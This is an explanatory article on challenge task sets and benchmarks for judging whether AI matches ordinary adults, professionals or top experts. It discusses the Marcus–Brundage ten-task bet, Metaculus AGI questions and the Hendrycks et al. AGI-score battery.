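# Challenge task sets for testing whether AI matches expert human performance

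## What these task sets are and what they compare

A challenge task set is a list of tasks, written in advance, that people use to test a claim about how capable artificial intelligence (AI) is. Usually the claim is that AI now matches human experts, or that a system amounts to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI with human-level ability across a wide range of tasks. Neither claim has a standard test. After executives at Nvidia and OpenAI said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, compared OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra with the tests researchers had proposed over the decades. The society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) states that there "is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI."

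People who write task sets commit themselves in advance to what AI would have to do. The best-known recent example is *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, in which Gary Marcus, a critic of current AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI, listed ten tasks and bet on whether AI would be able to do eight of them by that date.

A benchmark is a slightly different thing, a standard collection of test items with a scoring rule that developers use to compare one AI system with another. That comparison requires no information about people. To show whether an AI system performs at human level, a benchmark also needs a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, adds that the people should work under the same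 conditions as the AI system, with the same instructions, response format and access to tools.

*HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle both images and text. Of these reports, 52 gave no human baseline. Only one stated a time limit for its human participants, and only one gave the resolution of the screen they looked at. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, requires developers to state how many people took part in a human baseline, what qualifications they had and how the researchers recruited them. Developers who call the baseline "expert" must also name the field of expertise.

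People use the term AGI in several senses. Burnell and colleagues trace it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems usable wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence, and to Shane Legg, who coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, distinguishes how general a system is from how good it is, which the term tends to conflate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The early large language models were barely articulate but would attempt almost anything, and for that reason Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds that AGI arrived years ago. Others reserve the term for something close to superintelligence. Two people can therefore disagree about whether AGI has arrived while agreeing about what the machine can do.

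### Three meanings of "human level"

Like generality, "human level" is unclear. It can mean the performance of a typical adult, a working professional, or the best people alive, and these differ greatly.

Burnell and colleagues propose comparing AI systems with typical adults, using a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They would report the percentage of the sample that the AI system outperforms. For specialised skills, a high percentile can be misleading. If fewer than one adult in a hundred practises law, a system that outperforms 99% of all adults at legal drafting may still be worse than an average lawyer.

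The usual argument for comparing AI with professionals is that it would work beside or replace them. Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?* that nobody hires randomly selected humans to do most jobs. He describes an earlier Google DeepMind scheme that calls a system "competent" when it beats the 50th percentile of skilled people, "expert" when it beats the 90th, and "superintelligent" when it beats everyone. Researchers at the same laboratory have therefore proposed two different standards within about three years, and a system could pass the median on one but not the other.

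AI is hardest to compare with the best people alive, because no sample includes them. Burnell and colleagues concede that even a highly representative sample is unlikely to capture the full range of human ability. In practice, researchers who want this comparison name a prize or an achievement and ask judges whether the AI's work is at that level.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects more broadly that "human" is not a proper comparison class. People differ in education, culture and access to tools, there is no standard list of tasks for comparing them, and they fail at tasks that are trivial for a machine, such as large-scale arithmetic. These are good reasons to distrust the phrase "human level" on its own, but they have much less force against a test that specifies which people, tools and tasks it uses.

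A legal brief, the written argument that a lawyer files with a court, shows how much the choice of human comparison group matters. Most adults have never written one, so an AI system that produces an orderly brief citing real cases is already well above them. In *Are AI-generated briefs persuasive?*, Moskovitz (2026) grants that AI can produce well-researched and logically organised appellate briefs, which is about what one would hope for from a competent lawyer. But he holds that experienced appellate lawyers are still better at strategic judgment, at persuasion, and at anticipating the human factors that sway judges. On his account, the same brief meets the standard of a typical adult, arguably meets that of an ordinary practitioner, and falls short of that of the profession's leaders.

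Moskovitz directs an appellate practice, so he has an interest in that conclusion. Adam Unikowsky, an appellate lawyer with much the same interest, reached the opposite conclusion on a related task. According to Lawfare's *An AI Playground for the Courts* (2026), he gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 the briefs and precedents from a case he had argued before the US Supreme Court, then asked it the justices' actual questions. He concluded in July 2025 that a robot lawyer would be an above-average advocate there. The model sometimes missed the point of a question, and an above-average advocate in such a select group would not necessarily match its best members.

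In contract drafting, too, the size of AI's lead depends on which humans it is compared with. LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) reports a comparison on 30 drafting tasks. Human lawyers produced a reliable first draft 56.7% of the time, the best human lawyer 70%, and the best AI tool, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 73.3%. Gemini clearly beat the overall human figure, but it beat the best lawyer by only one contract, if both drafted all 30. The best lawyer in the study may also not be the best contract lawyer alive.

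### Why anyone would mix easy tasks with hard ones

A list of expert tasks may not be enough to test whether AI matches experts, though it often would be for a person. Someone who writes excellent appellate briefs can almost certainly also follow the plot of a film, so an examiner wouldn't need to check.

Examinations for people depend on this kind of inference. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, explains why it fails for machines in *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence* (2021). Test designers want to distinguish people from one another, so they leave out abilities that all people share, such as common sense and knowing when to say "I don't know". They also calibrate the difficulty of their questions on people, and that calibration does not carry over to machines. A program of that time might answer a school examination question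 about what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts, but fail when asked whether one can fold a watermelon. These examples are now out of date, but the argument depends only on machines having a different pattern of strengths and weaknesses from people.

Researchers have known a strong version of this since the 1980s as Moravec's paradox. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it would be difficult or impossible to make a machine see and move about as well as a one-year-old. He argued that seeing and moving feel effortless because they evolved over a billion years, while abstract thought is recent and we do it badly, so we overrate how hard it is. Chess had earlier led the field to the opposite view. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) recalls that Allen Newell and his co-authors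 wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor." The machines that beat the best human players in the 1990s could do very little else.

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has ever tested the paradox. A test would require sampling tasks, rating how difficult each is for people and for machines, and checking how the two ratings are related. Researchers pay little attention to the many tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, or to those that seem hard for both, such as picking hit songs. The remaining tasks are those on which people and machines differ, and a collection chosen this way will show an inverse relation between the two ratings whether or not one exists in general. He adds that the paradox predicts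 badly. Computer vision was a standard example of something machines could not do until deep learning transformed it in about 2012.

Narayanan is probably right to doubt the strong claim that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines. The case for mixing tasks that people find hard with tasks they find easy rests on a weaker claim, which his essay supports, that difficulty for people is an unreliable guide to difficulty for machines. If we can't predict which tasks a system will fail, we have to include both kinds to find out.

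Current systems give plenty of evidence for the weaker claim. Researchers call their ability "jagged", an image that goes back to a 2023 field experiment with management consultants, cited in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026). AI substantially improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. The paper describes models as highly competent in some areas and highly error-prone in others, so a model can be very good on average and still be hard to rely on for a particular task. GPT-6 Astra is somewhat uneven in this way. AGI Society lists its scores as 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a benchmark of work automation. However, the two benchmarks do not share a scale, and without human baselines for both, the scores do not show how far the model is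 from human performance on each.

Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese essay on why GPT-6 does not yet count as AGI, describes an AI system that ran a small shop in San Francisco. The system fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave without much thought, and lost $62,000 in its first four months. This is only one shop, and many human shopkeepers lose money too. But no one would think to test whether a candidate who could do advanced mathematics could also pay the rent on time.

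People's abilities are uneven too, but *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) suggests that this matters less because competent adults notice their weak spots and compensate, like a student who gets a D on a midterm and works twice as hard. The paper argues that current AI models have trouble monitoring themselves this way, which makes our intuitions about how their ability carries over from one task to the next badly wrong.

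There is also a practical reason. Am I Stronger Yet?'s *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, from early 2025, criticizes benchmarks for covering what is easy to measure. It opens with Jack Morris's joke that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, "before it can reliably plan me a weekend trip to Boston". AI could succeed on a list containing only problems of that kind, and readers still wouldn't know whether it could plan the trip.

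A mixed set is a challenge task set that includes both tasks most adults can do and tasks only exceptional experts can do. Burnell and colleagues recommend the same kind of mix for AI testing in general, with some tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, and others at the limits of human capability.

### Older proposals

The AGI Society's overview is a convenient guide to the long history of this idea. Three of the proposals it lists come up often.

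The oldest of these tests is Alan Turing's imitation game, from *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing started with a party game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. He then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would misidentify the players as often. In later versions, the judge tries to tell a machine from a person. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, assumes that language models can now pass. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) counters that they have passed only a very simple version, with the help of prompts that researchers had tuned for deception. The test compares machines with people in ordinary conversation, which requires no expertise.

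The coffee test started as a remark by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak that no robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting* turned the remark into a test with rules. The robot must knock, explain itself to a householder who knows nothing about robotics, find the kitchen and the equipment, make the coffee to the householder's taste, and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may physically help it. Most ten-year-olds could do this with a little practice, so it is the purest test of the typical-person standard and a direct application of Moravec's point.

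Nils Nilsson's 2005 employment test would measure AI progress by the fraction of jobs ordinarily performed by humans that machines could do acceptably. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reproduces his sample of occupations, which ranges from dishwasher and roofer's helper to paralegal, financial examiner and geographer. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2026) proposes a related test, the "Turing-AGI Test", which uses a skilled human as the standard to check claims that someone has built AGI.

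Of the three, Nilsson's set is the closest to a mixed one, since almost anyone could do some of its jobs and others take years of training. It does not require matching the best people alive, but the whole set may be harder than anything one person has done. MIRI imagined turning it into a long series of vocational exams, one per job, and doubted that any single human could pass them all.

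## The case for one list running from ordinary to exceptional tasks

The argument for a mixed set is that general intelligence covers many kinds of task, so success in a few areas is not enough to show it. Marcus made this argument in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, written at the end of May 2022 after Elon Musk predicted AGI by 2029. He quoted the cognitive scientists Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl, who hold that the mind has many parts, and that seeing a colour works differently from planning a vacation. A system could be excellent at one and hopeless at the other. Marcus proposed five very different tasks, and wrote that if AI managed only one or two of them, "we can't very well say we have nailed the general part".

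Marcus treats reliability as being as important as breadth. He defined AGI as flexible, general intelligence whose resourcefulness and reliability are "comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence", and Shane Legg said he was happy with that definition. Marcus worried that AI systems learn from large amounts of data, which hardly exist for rare situations. A system that handles everyday situations well can therefore look nearly finished when it isn't. He gave the example of a Tesla that was driving itself to its owner, who had summoned it, when it hit a $3 million jet parked at a mostly empty airport. Human drivers can avoid a parked jet even though few have ever practised doing so.

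For the same reason, it isn't enough for a machine to beat an untrained person. A legal brief can be better than what most adults would write and still be useless to a client if it cites a case that doesn't exist.

The remaining argument is that naming the tasks makes public debate more honest. Marcus told Musk that the vagueness of "AGI" was bad for both sides of a bet and that they needed ground rules. Days later, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, accused Musk of misleading the public about how far AI still had to go. If a forecaster commits to named tasks and a date, other people can check the forecast. Brundage, who expected AI to do well, accepted this as readily as the sceptical Marcus did, and a strength of their bet is that they agreed on the tasks before either knew the result.

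### From one challenge to ten tasks

In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, posing as a sarcastic 13-year-old boy from Odessa, fooled about a third of the judges in a Turing test, largely by avoiding their questions. Marcus responded on the New Yorker's blog with a "comprehension challenge", which a program would fail if it dodged the questions. As he recalls in Scientific American's *The Search for a New Test of Artificial Intelligence*, the goal was a program that could watch any television show or YouTube video and answer questions about it, such as why Walter White, the main character of *Breaking Bad*, considered having his partner killed.

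In *Toward a Comprehension Challenge, Using Crowdsourcing as a Tool*, Paritosh and Marcus (2016) explained why such an ordinary skill needed a test. Existing reading tests, like the exams for people that Davis describes, leave out the questions that nearly everyone would get right. Paritosh and Marcus imagined a newly published spy thriller with no study guide online. They found it hard to imagine an adequate general AI that could not say who leaked the secrets and why the hero flew to Moscow, as an ordinary reader could.

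They also proposed collecting the questions through a three-person game. A reader and a judge have the story, but a guesser never sees it. In each round, either the reader or the guesser asks a question and both answer it. The judge, who can't see who wrote which answer, tries to pick out the reader. The question and answers then go on a shared whiteboard, from which the guesser gradually learns the story. When the judge can no longer tell the two players apart, the whiteboard should hold about as much as a person would get from the story itself, and researchers can use its questions to test a machine. Organisers could set the level of the test by choosing who plays, such as second-graders or doctors.

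Marcus, meanwhile, had set out with two colleagues, Francesca Rossi and Manuela Veloso, to find a single replacement for Turing's test, but they soon decided that intelligence, like athletic prowess, needed several tests. In January 2015 they gathered about 50 researchers in Austin, Texas, who settled on a competition with multiple events. One event used Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that people resolve by common sense. In "The trophy would not fit into the brown suitcase because it was too big", "it" must be the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", it must be the suitcase. When four systems attempted 60 such questions in 2016, the best got 58% right, against a pass mark of 90%. The Austin researchers also proposed school science exams and a construction task for robots. Children or ordinary adults could do all of these tasks.

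Expert tasks came in with the 2022 letter to Musk. Marcus adapted its five tasks from something he and Ernest Davis had written at the request of someone working with Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. He phrased them as predictions of what AI would still be unable to do in 2029, and arranged them from the easiest for most people to those requiring the most expertise:

- watch a film and say accurately what is going on
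- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it, including what is only implied
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- convert mathematical proofs from the published literature into a form that a computer can check

Marcus offered to bet Musk $100,000, with Musk winning if AI could do at least three of the tasks. Within a week, Vivek Wadhwa and others had raised the offer to $500,000. Musk had not replied.

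The tasks for exceptional people date from 2024, when Musk made the much stronger claim that AI would be "smarter than any one human" by around the end of the following year. Marcus, in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, took this to mean that AI would be able to do any intellectual work that any human can do. A single counterexample would refute that, so it made sense to look for counterexamples among the best people. He listed three things that some of the most skilled humans do at least occasionally: write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, and make scientific discoveries good enough for a Nobel Prize. He also listed eleven things that he said ordinary people do, from driving in an unfamiliar place to babysitting. This time he offered Musk $1 million, and the businessman Damion Hankejh raised the offer to $10 million, but Musk again did not reply.

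### The ten tasks of the bet

Marcus and Brundage drew their ten-task list from these two sources and published it on 30 December 2024. They describe four tasks as ones we might expect ordinary adults to do, two as requiring the ability of human experts, and four as reaching the limits of the most proficient people. They don't label the tasks individually, so the grouping below follows the order of their list.

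| Whose ability | Task | Earlier list |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Watch a new mainstream film without reading reviews, follow the twists, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about the characters and their motives | 2022 and 2024 |
| Ordinary adults | Read a new mainstream novel and answer the same kinds of question, going beyond the literal text | 2022 |
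| Ordinary adults | Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations (invented facts) | 2024 |
| Ordinary adults | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | 2024 |
| Experts | Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases | 2024 |
| Experts | Reliably write bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines from an ordinary-language description or by working with a non-expert, without just joining existing libraries together | 2022 |
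| Exceptional experts | Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help | 2024 |
| Exceptional experts | Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | 2024 |
| Exceptional experts | Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human help | 2024 |
| Exceptional experts | Convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can verify | 2022 |

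The boundaries between the groups are not firm. In his 2024 essay, Marcus counted legal briefs among the things ordinary people do, but in the bet they come fifth, among the expert tasks, which is surely the better place for them.

Much of the demand for reliability comes from the wording. The film must be previously unseen, the game can be "almost any" new one, and the proofs are "arbitrary", so a developer can't prepare for a known example. But the tasks are less concrete than they look. One reader who commented on Marcus and Brundage's post pointed out that 10,000 lines of code might be an operating system kernel or an ordinary website, and that a line in one programming language can do far more than a line in another. Another complained that the bet sets no standard for repeatability, so one lucky brief with no invented cases might count as success. A third had argued with others about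 how far a film character was meant to be a Nazi sympathiser, and even people who had seen the film more than five times couldn't settle it. Marcus replied that he would accept "hard to say" as a great answer if the machine gave considerations on each side. That seems a sensible standard, though a judge would have to apply it case by case. The three-person game of 2016 would have supplied a fuller set of questions for the film and the novel, but the bet includes no such procedure.

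### Why the terms are as they are

Marcus and Brundage excluded physical tasks because they didn't want the result to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware, and because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. This removed seven of the eleven "ordinary" tasks from 2024, including cleaning an unfamiliar house and looking after an elderly person, as well as the cooking task from 2022. They kept all the other tasks. The 2024 essay had eleven tasks for ordinary people and three for exceptional people, while the bet has four of each.

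The exclusion of physical tasks is the main weakness in the claim that the list covers the whole human range. If Moravec was right about which abilities are hard for machines, the bettors removed many of the best tests. The exclusion is reasonable for a bet about thinking, but a machine could do all ten tasks and still be unable to do an ordinary physical task such as making breakfast. One reader made a related complaint, that the era of language models had biased the list toward things AI companies wished their models could do.

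The tasks also cannot be split among ten completely separate systems, each able to do one. Otherwise, a chess program, a translation program and a pocket calculator could together pass for a general intelligence. Some tailoring is acceptable because people prepare too. Nobody expects a person to write an Oscar-calibre screenplay without ever having seen a film or tried to write a screenplay. Marcus and Brundage therefore suggest a rough limit on this preparation of about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task, or $10 million and about two years of one person's labour for all ten. That is generous for adapting an existing model, but much too little for building ten new ones from nothing.

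AI passes a task if it could do it within that budget by the end of 2027, whether or not anyone sells a product that does it. Companies have little reason to spend money on tasks such as converting old proofs, and the bettors didn't want AI to fail a task merely because nobody had tried it. The drawback is that the judges will have to estimate what an attempt at any untried task would have achieved.

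### The stakes and what forecasters thought

If AI can do at least eight of the tasks, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can do fewer, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Brundage therefore risks ten times as much as he can win, and the odds show how confident he had to be for the bet to make sense. Let *p* be the probability that AI does eight or more. Brundage breaks even when his expected gain equals his expected loss:

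2,000 × *p* = 20,000 × (1 − *p*)

This gives *p* = 20,000 / 22,000, or about 91%. At any lower probability, Brundage loses money on average. Both men have promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, but this doesn't change the calculation, because the winner chooses the charity. Brundage may have cared more about making his forecast public than about the money.

The odds are very weak evidence of what Marcus believes. He comes out ahead on average if his chance of winning is above 9%, so he could have accepted the odds while being anything from doubtful to certain that he would win. The post includes a later request that readers not infer his beliefs from the odds.

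Other forecasters thought Brundage had made a poor bet. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* together gave him a 17% chance of winning. At that probability, his expected loss was about $16,000, and a fair bet would have required Marcus to put up almost five dollars for each dollar of Brundage's.

These forecasters were not generally pessimistic about AI. Metaculus showed a 96% chance that AI would do more than two of the five tasks from the letter to Musk before 2030, with 99% for the novel and 90% for converting proofs. Musk's side of that bet could win without a prize-calibre book or discovery, and had two more years. Those differences probably explain the gap between 96% and 17% more than any disagreement about how fast AI was improving.

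Marcus also predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of such forecasts, judged him correct. However, Brundage could have agreed with that forecast and still expected to win two years later. The 17% also dates from the first weeks of the bet, and forecasters on the same site have since moved their date for AGI earlier in one of two older questions about it.

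### Two other lists that cover a wide range

Since 2020, Metaculus has asked when AI will pass two sets of tests, one easier than the other. The easier set, in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), has four criteria, which a single system must meet. It must pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot competition, get at least 90% on Winograd schemas, and reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission exam. It must also learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play. The question describes all of these as "easily completable by a typical college-educated human", in the wording Matuschak reproduces in his notes on AGI forecasts.

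Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, set a higher standard. One system must hold up in a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it and who can send images and audio as well as text. It must also assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions. On a large academic exam, it must answer at least 75% of the questions correctly in every subject and average 90% overall. It must also solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a betting site, describes these criteria as "completable by at least some humans". Holding a conversation is an ordinary ability, but few people could score that well in every academic subject, so this set also mixes ordinary and exceptional tasks. It includes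 the physical task that Marcus and Brundage would have left out, but no task close to Nobel Prize-level work.

Both questions were still open in mid-2026, when Metaculus gave these dates:

| Question | Median forecast, autumn 2025 | Median forecast, mid-2026 | Middle half of forecasts, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | August 2027 | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
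| General AI | October 2033 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

Forecasters moved their date for the harder achievement almost three years earlier but hardly changed their date for the easier one, probably because the easier one includes playing an Atari game. When GPT-4 was new, Matuschak guessed that a specially trained version could meet the first three criteria of the easier question, but he didn't see how to make it play in real time. In February 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the management professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four criteria as met, all but the game. His count also combined results from three models, GPT-4.5 for the conversation, GPT-3 for the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 for the SAT, whereas the question requires one system to meet every criterion.

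Few developers have a reason to test a new language model on a 1984 video game under these exact conditions, and the Metaculus question stays open until someone does and announces it. Marcus and Brundage's feasibility rule avoids this kind of delay, because their judges could decide that a model would manage the game if someone tried it. However, Metaculus's approach depends less on judgment.

The research group AI Impacts built its list for another purpose, to ask AI researchers when they expected AI to be able to do each task. *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* (2016) contains 32 tasks, all of which the group used in its 2016 survey. They range from folding laundry and answering calls at a bank to winning the World Series of Poker, writing a best-selling novel and proving theorems fit for the top mathematics journals. Most of the tasks specify the human performance that AI must match or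 beat. The laundry robot must be as good and as fast as the median clothing-store employee, a game-playing program must match a novice after ten minutes, and a running robot must beat the fastest people over five kilometres. This makes the list more exact than the bet, which sets no such standard for "Oscar-caliber" or "persuasive".

For her survey, Grace (2016) wanted tasks from across the subfields of AI, including some that were nearly done and some that were very hard. But she preferred tasks close to a single narrow project, because researchers would find them easier to think about. A five-kilometre race was a better choice than an interpretive dance-off, which needs a broader mixture of skills. A reader replied that the survey should also ask when one system would be able to do several of the tasks together, since combining abilities might take longer than acquiring each of them. Marcus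 and Brundage later adopted the requirement that one system do several tasks. Without it, a list can show how AI is advancing in many separate areas, but a different program may be responsible for each advance.

The wide range of difficulty was still useful. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the researchers' forecasts with what happened. They expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2019, and it was. They expected good answers to questions with no definite answer in 2026, but AI gave them in 2022. They didn't expect AI to write a best-selling novel until 2046. Because the forecast dates spanned almost three decades, readers could see within a few years whether the forecasts were too slow. If every task had been as hard as writing a best-selling novel, they would have had nothing to check for a long time. The bet's ordinary tasks can likewise give both sides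 something to check before anyone has to decide what counts as a Nobel-calibre discovery.

### Do the hardest tasks test for superintelligence?

Several readers of the bet objected to the prize-calibre tasks. One, who expected AI to be much smarter than the average person by 2027, wrote that AI able to write such books or make such discoveries would be substantially beyond AGI and close to superintelligence. Another said the tasks set a standard that 99.99999% of humans could not meet. Matuschak had similarly said he thought the harder Metaculus question described a weak superintelligence, although its tasks are far easier than winning a Nobel Prize.

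Defenders of the list can answer that general ability has never meant only average ability. Marcus's 2022 definition puts AGI at human level "or beyond". Some humans do write great novels and make great discoveries, so a test that stopped at following a film would leave out much of what human intelligence can do. Musk's 2024 claim was explicitly about the smartest individuals, so no list of ordinary tasks could have tested it.

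This is a good reason to include the hard tasks, but a weaker reason to make success depend on them. Under Marcus's definition, a machine only has to match people's flexibility and reliability to qualify. No individual meets the standard of the whole list either. A Nobel laureate in chemistry is not expected to write an Oscar-calibre screenplay as well. And since only six of the ten tasks are ordinary or professional, AI must do at least two of the exceptional ones to reach eight. If a system completed seven tasks by following every film, writing sound briefs and code, and converting any proof it was given, Brundage would still lose his $20,000, though many people would call the system AGI. Marcus and Brundage agreed only that eight would be strong evidence of generality, and did not say what seven would mean.

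## The case for setting the bar at ordinary people

The main argument for leaving out elite tasks, such as the prize-calibre ones in Marcus and Brundage's bet, is that hardly anyone could do them, yet nobody concludes that everyone else lacks general intelligence. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, which explains how the foundation designs its tests, calls the human mind "our only existence proof of general intelligence". If nearly everyone would fail a test, it must be measuring something other than general intelligence, or something in addition to it.

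Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, takes a similar view and has disagreed with Marcus about it. In 2025 he defined AGI as an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do, and called this "the natural minimum bar". Kahn (2026) points out in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* that this definition does not specify which things or which people.

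ARC Prize also objects to what expert tasks measure. Skill depends heavily on prior knowledge and practice, so a developer with enough training data can improve a system's skill at a particular task without making it any better at learning new ones. On this view, an excellent legal brief may mostly reflect how many briefs were in the model's training data. Training data helps less on tasks that need little prior knowledge.

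The performance of ordinary people is also easier to measure than that of top experts, because it is much easier to recruit a few hundred members of the public than a few hundred Nobel laureates.

### A battery of ordinary abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a single well-educated adult, rather than the combined knowledge of all such adults. The paper's 33 authors include the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Marcus himself, who had made the bet ten months earlier. The paper's definition requires no exceptional work. It is compatible with the bet, which treats its tasks as evidence of generality and not as a definition of it, but a system could meet one standard long before the other.

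The paper turns the definition into a test by using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. The theory draws on more than a century of research in which researchers gave people many mental tests and looked for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. It treats each group as a sign of a broad ability, such as visual processing, and divides that ability into narrower ones, such as finding a path through a maze. Most major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow this scheme, at least implicitly.

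Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and gave each 10% of a total "AGI Score". They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025). The sample items below are paraphrased from the paper.

| Ability (10 points each) | Sample item | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | What happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete? | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
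| Mathematics | Work out how many pens Janet has after buying several bags | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Does a shopper know that the chips in a can she picks up are mouldy? | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | After watching the film *Wicked*, say who took credit for levitating Nessarose | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the ending of the novel draft I showed you yesterday | 0 | 0 |
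| Long-term memory retrieval | Describe Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign (he never had one) | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Which of these flat shapes cannot fold into the cube? | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Do "tref" and "gref" rhyme? | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The battery was designed so that most adults could answer most of these questions. The model that got full marks for mathematics had no memory of the previous day's conversation. The *Wicked* question, which requires only basic answers about a film, is similar to the first task of the bet, which also requires knowing when to laugh.

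The total more than doubled in the two years between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but not all of the rise came from better thinking. Of the 30 extra points, 10 came from visual and auditory processing, where GPT-4 scored zero because the version the researchers tested couldn't take in images or sound. Another 13 came from mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning. Of the 43 points that GPT-5 missed, 22 were in the three kinds of memory.

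Developers have ways around these gaps. A model that can't store new memories can reread a very long record of its work, and a model that misremembers facts can look them up. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they make AI look more general than it is. They say that rereading everything takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. One could reply that people also keep diaries and use libraries. An employer would not care how an assistant remembered a client's instructions, as long as it did. The objection is strongest where the workaround breaks down, and only longer tasks can show whether it does.

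The battery in *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, has no fixed set of questions. The paper describes each task and gives examples, and anyone can then grade a model by hand using the best tests available. This makes it harder for a developer to raise the score by training on the answers, a problem known as contamination. Hendrycks and colleagues also advise graders to rephrase questions as a further check. But different graders can reach different totals, and no one has to keep the scores current. In August 2026 the project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so there was no official score for any model released that year.

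Better reasoning alone would not have raised GPT-5's total much. It already had seven of the ten points for on-the-spot reasoning, so earning the other three would have brought its score from 57% to 60%. The rest would have to come mostly from memory, vision and speed. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, one of the 33 authors, read the 57% as about halfway to AGI and thought that ordinary research and engineering would supply most of the remainder. He forecast a 50% chance of a score of at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later said that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

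### How ordinary is the standard?

The battery's standard is higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered all the tested areas, not just someone with a college degree. Their general knowledge items include the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the molecular shape of sulfur tetrafluoride, and plenty of graduates would miss both. They also acknowledge that the examples are in English and reflect a particular culture.

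Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind would use people's actual results instead. Their March 2026 framework also has ten parts, which they call cognitive faculties, including perception, attention, learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition. They would test AI on each faculty and compare its results with those of the representative sample of adults described earlier. According to Kahn, they suggest that AI would have to at least match the median person on all ten to count as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues add their ten scores together, and they warn that the total can hide a zero in one of them.

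DeepMind has not finished the tests. It offered $200,000 in prizes on Kaggle, a machine learning competition website, for evaluations of the five faculties that existing benchmarks cover worst. These gaps exist because a good test of social understanding or of learning over time takes much more work to create than an arithmetic question, which a researcher can write in a minute.

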